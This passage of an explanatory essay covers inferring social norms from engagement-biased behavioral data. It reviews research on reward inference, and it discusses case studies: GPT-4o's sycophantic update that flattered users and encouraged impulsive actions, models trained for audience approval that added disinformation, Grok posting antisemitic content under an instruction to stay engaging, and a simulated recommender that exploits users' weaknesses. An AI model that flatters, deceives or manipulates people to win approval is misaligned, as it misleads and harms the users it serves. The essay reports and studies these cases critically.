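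The third row is more dangerous because it gives one clear answer that is wrong for this user, with no warning. Kim and colleagues prove guarantees that hold only if the declared limits include the truth. When nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance. For a norm, it would be safer to publish how the answer changes with the limits, as the table does, because good performance at predicting clicks would not show which limits are right.

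Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of reward functions that fit their behavior. Even if nobody behaves well, the remaining reward functions can all be close to the true one, as long as every badly wrong one is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's behavior. But a reward function that values everything equally always fits, so Kim and colleagues pick the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline known to be worse, such as random behavior. An analyst studying civility would need to know something about the norm already to decide what counts as worse conduct.

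An analyst can also report predictions as ranges. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an AI system's choices in new conditions from its behavior in old ones. They assume that the system picks whatever it expects to work best and that its beliefs about the old conditions are accurate.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the old data, 40% of patients had that level anyway. All of them would do well on A, and half would do well on B. The advantage that the AI sees in A, on a scale from −1 to 1, must then lie between

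$$P_A(z, \text{good}) + P_B(z, \text{bad}) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

and

$$1 - P_A(z, \text{bad}) - P_B(z, \text{good}) = 1 - 0 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

where $z$ is the blood pressure level and $P_A(z, \text{good})$ is the share of all patients who have that level and do well on A. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. It is 1.2 wide because 60% of patients had a different blood pressure. If only 10% had, it would be 0.2 wide. By the same reasoning, an analyst learns little about how people would behave in a chronological feed from a record in which hardly anyone used one.

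Data from several environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, the range always runs from −1 to 1. The range also widens if the observer sees only a proxy for the agent's goal, and a proxy with no known relation to that goal gives no information. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behavior alone cannot show whether an agent considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Their results concern AI systems with accurate beliefs, and people who don't understand the feed they are using are probably even harder to predict.

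### Planting a bias and trying to recover the values

Researchers can test the method on simulated users, whose values they choose, because nobody knows real users' true values. For the invented forum, they would program 900 members to reject insults and 100 to accept them, add a bias such as a tendency to be drawn to quarrels, and run the posts through a simulated ranking. They would then give the method only the resulting log and compare its estimate of the share of members who accept insults with the true 10%.

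Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind outside social media. Their simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a different single portal and walked past the other 19. The table shows how far the truly best route fell short when scored by the inferred rewards, where 0 is perfect.

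| What the demonstrators knew | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method tends to give higher rewards to common actions. When 19 of 20 people walk past a portal, it learns that walking past is good, and adding more people of the same kind doesn't correct the error. On social media, it could likewise learn that insults are good when they are common but widely disliked. The feasible-set method did much better, but the researchers supplied the limits and all the demonstrators had the same goal, advantages that an analyst of a real forum would not have.

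A good test also includes cases that no method could tell apart. For example, one simulated user likes angry posts, and another prefers calm posts but gets a push of 2 from the platform toward angry ones. Both pick the angry post 80% of the time. A method that reports a taste for anger looks perfect if researchers simulate only the first user, but it is wrong about the second. For both users, the method should report that the data fit either explanation.

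Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that the same problem arises with users who learn from experience. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and updates their beliefs about how good each one is. A user with a fixed bias sees a share $u$ of good outcomes as good, and mistakes a share $v$ of bad outcomes for good ones. An option that is really good with probability $\mu$ then seems good with probability

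$$u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

If $\mu = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.4$, the option seems good 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really is good 70% of the time, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the two apart.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the researcher can intervene. People with this bias discount bad outcomes when they expect good ones. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by taking an option someone is already confident about and making it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a biased one keeps choosing it. This test can fail to detect a fixed bias, for example if the user recognizes every failure but misses some successes. On a real platform, it would also mean deliberately giving people bad experiences.

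Someone other than the method's designers should choose which biases to plant. Otherwise the designers may test only for biases they already had in mind, and the method will pass because its built-in assumptions match the test. Even a method that passes may fail on real people, who could have biases that nobody simulated.

### Checking the norm where incentives differ

An analyst also needs to test the inferred norm on data that the same ranking and rewards did not produce. If the estimated share of users who accept insults had fallen from 40% to 25% in the week of July 2026 when X changed how it weighted replies, the method would probably have been measuring X's ranking rather than users' views.

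An estimate that stays the same across two feeds is weaker evidence, because both feeds can share a distortion. For example, people who switch to a chronological feed still follow accounts the algorithm showed them. A private survey of randomly chosen members is a better check because their answers can't earn likes. If the method estimates that 31% of forum members accept insults and the survey finds 10%, give or take four points, the method has failed.

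The analyst should compare judgments of individual posts as well as totals. Suppose the model and a majority of respondents each call 50 of 100 posts acceptable. The totals match, but if only 25 posts are in both groups, the model is doing no better than chance. The posts should be new to the model, and its judgments must be compared with something other than the signal it learned from. Measuring how well DGRO predicts votes, for example, could not show where the votes were misleading.

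### The thumbs-up button in ChatGPT

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, shows what can happen when developers check a model with the same signal they used to train it. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

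OpenAI first wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

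OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Their responses included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of evidence that had been used to train the model.

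Someone may give an answer a thumbs-up because they enjoyed it, without thinking an adviser should give it. If Maria asks whether her insulting reply was justified, she may like hearing that it was, even if she believes a good friend would tell her otherwise.

The case gives moderate support to the view that such ratings are misleading evidence of what people endorse. OpenAI knew its own training process and had little reason to invent the problem. But it called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and did not publish a test of the thumbs data alone. It also wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said in comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

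OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or flaws in the model's personality, even when user trials look good. That policy would let a few testers' doubts outweigh many users' ratings, which is reasonable if the ratings measure the wrong thing.

Meta still uses such signals, but gives them a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Because users' reactions were noisy, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' rankings of replies. It tried predicting five reactions, including love emojis and written feedback, but kept only two: whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to select training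 examples.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released increased engagement, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Training for engagement therefore doesn't have to make everything else worse. However, the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so Meta's human check would miss the same problems as its training goal. Nie and colleagues treat continuing a chat within ten minutes as a sign of satisfaction, but people also continue because they are annoyed or cannot stop.

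### Training on popular posts

Language models can also absorb the effects of engagement from the text they learn to predict. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* by giving four small models further training on Twitter posts. They sorted a million posts in two ways. The first method labeled posts "junk" if they had fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. The second method used a language model to separate sensational or attention-seeking posts from better ones.

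Selecting by engagement did more damage. The table shows its effects on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model.

| Test | Before training | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step (higher is better) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information from long texts (higher is better) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
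| Psychopathy on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The researchers trained both groups in the same way on about the same amount of text, so the choice of posts very likely caused the difference. Popularity and length had separate effects. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the reasoning score was 16.6 points lower for junk than for comparison posts. When they selected by length alone, it was 10.0 points lower. Length had the larger effect on the risk score for harmful instructions, which rose by 28.6 points with short posts and 6.4 points with popular ones. The safety problem therefore seems to come mostly from brevity, which is a weak indicator of engagement.

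The personality scores are harder to interpret. Even training on the ignored posts raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and the score did not rise steadily with the share of junk. The model trained on 50% junk scored 29.4, while the one trained on 20% scored 39.3.

The experiment is strong evidence that training on text selected by engagement can harm a model, at least for small models and Twitter posts, but weak evidence that models learn false norms this way, because the researchers did not test the models on which behavior is acceptable. The most common failure on the science questions was answering without reasoning, which a model could pick up from short posts without learning anything about how people should behave.

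Further training on ordinary instructions repaired only part of the damage. Even with ten times as many examples as before, the reasoning score stayed 17.3 points below its original level. It is probably easier to remove such posts beforehand. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) tests a selection method called RISE on a pool of 50,000 samples, 90% of them junk. Of the 5,000 samples RISE picked, 87.6% were good, compared with 65.1% for an older method. But a filter for quality would also keep a long, well-written insult, so it would not correct a wrong inference about what people approve of.

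### Models trained to win an audience

When a model learns from what an audience prefers, it can become less truthful even if nobody asks it to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the preferred versions. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

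With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one post, the model changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The simulated readers judged the posts without seeing the article, so they could not reward accuracy directly.

This trade-off is not inevitable. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful content did increase on average in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though often by less than one percentage point.

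The paper's summary makes some trade-offs look neater than they were. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

The study gives moderate support to the idea that optimizing for approval can undermine a norm such as honesty. The researchers controlled the training and compared each model with the same model before training, but the audience was artificial. They also showed real people sales pitches from one trained model, and people preferred these to the original model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people approve of misleading ones.

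### Grok's instruction to be engaging

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update with "deprecated code," which it said made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts, including extremist ones.

Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces a fuller explanation from xAI. The company said it had run experiments to find which of Grok's instructions were responsible, and identified three. Grok was instructed not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

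In effect, Grok used a very local descriptive norm, the way people wrote in a thread, as the standard for its own reply.

This case is only weak evidence about training on distorted records, because xAI attributed the behavior to instructions that Grok received after training and did not publish its experiments. Training may still have contributed. PolitiFact quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who said that Grok had learned partly from X posts, but also that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its behavior.

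xAI removed the three instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the new ones told Grok to assume that posts on X are biased and not to engage with users who try to provoke it. They still encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them. A related problem soon appeared in the newer Grok 4. According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, when users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It then repeated the name, so a joke that had spread because people found it shocking or funny became the model's evidence about itself.

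### The danger in knowing people's weaknesses

Even an accurate inference can cause harm if a system uses it for the wrong purpose. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what people value, such as its storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user finishes a video is

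$$\exp(-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2)$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from their weaknesses. The value to the user is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, compared with 0 for doing something else. Only preferences count towards this value.

Suppose one video fits a user's preferences well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$) but not their weaknesses ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.6$). The user has a 52% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to them. A second video fits their preferences less well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$) but exploits their weaknesses ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$). The recommender picks the second video, which the user has a 78% chance of finishing, even though it leaves them worse off by 5.

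Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with data on both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 per video. When a recommender instead picked the video each user would value most, users finished only 46% of its videos, but each video was worth about 3 to them.

A recommender that started with knowledge of only people's preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it discovered their weaknesses. One that started with knowledge of only their weaknesses did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what they liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an algorithm to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation illustrates this conclusion but does not test it on real people, and they assumed that exploiting a weakness brings the user no benefit.

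Methods that correct for bias produce knowledge that a manipulative system could use. An analyst who finds that displaying angry posts first adds 2 to a user's apparent preference for them can subtract the 2 and learn that the user prefers calm posts. A platform could use the same number to decide what to display first. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* therefore recommends learning values directly instead of modeling people's biases and working back from their behavior.

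Asking people what they endorse reduces the need for such models but does not remove it, since answers can be biased too. Analysts can limit the risk by estimating biases for groups rather than individuals. A norm is a fact about a group, so they can often correct an estimate of it without profiling Maria's weaknesses. Such a profile would be very useful to someone who wanted to keep her scrolling. Analysts could also keep the bias estimates away from the people who design the ranking.

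Secrecy would not be enough, however. Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a recommender that began with no knowledge of its users. It gradually learned to exploit their weaknesses from which videos they finished, and moved towards the same harmful results as the recommender that had known everything from the start. The recommender that benefited its users was the only one with a different goal.
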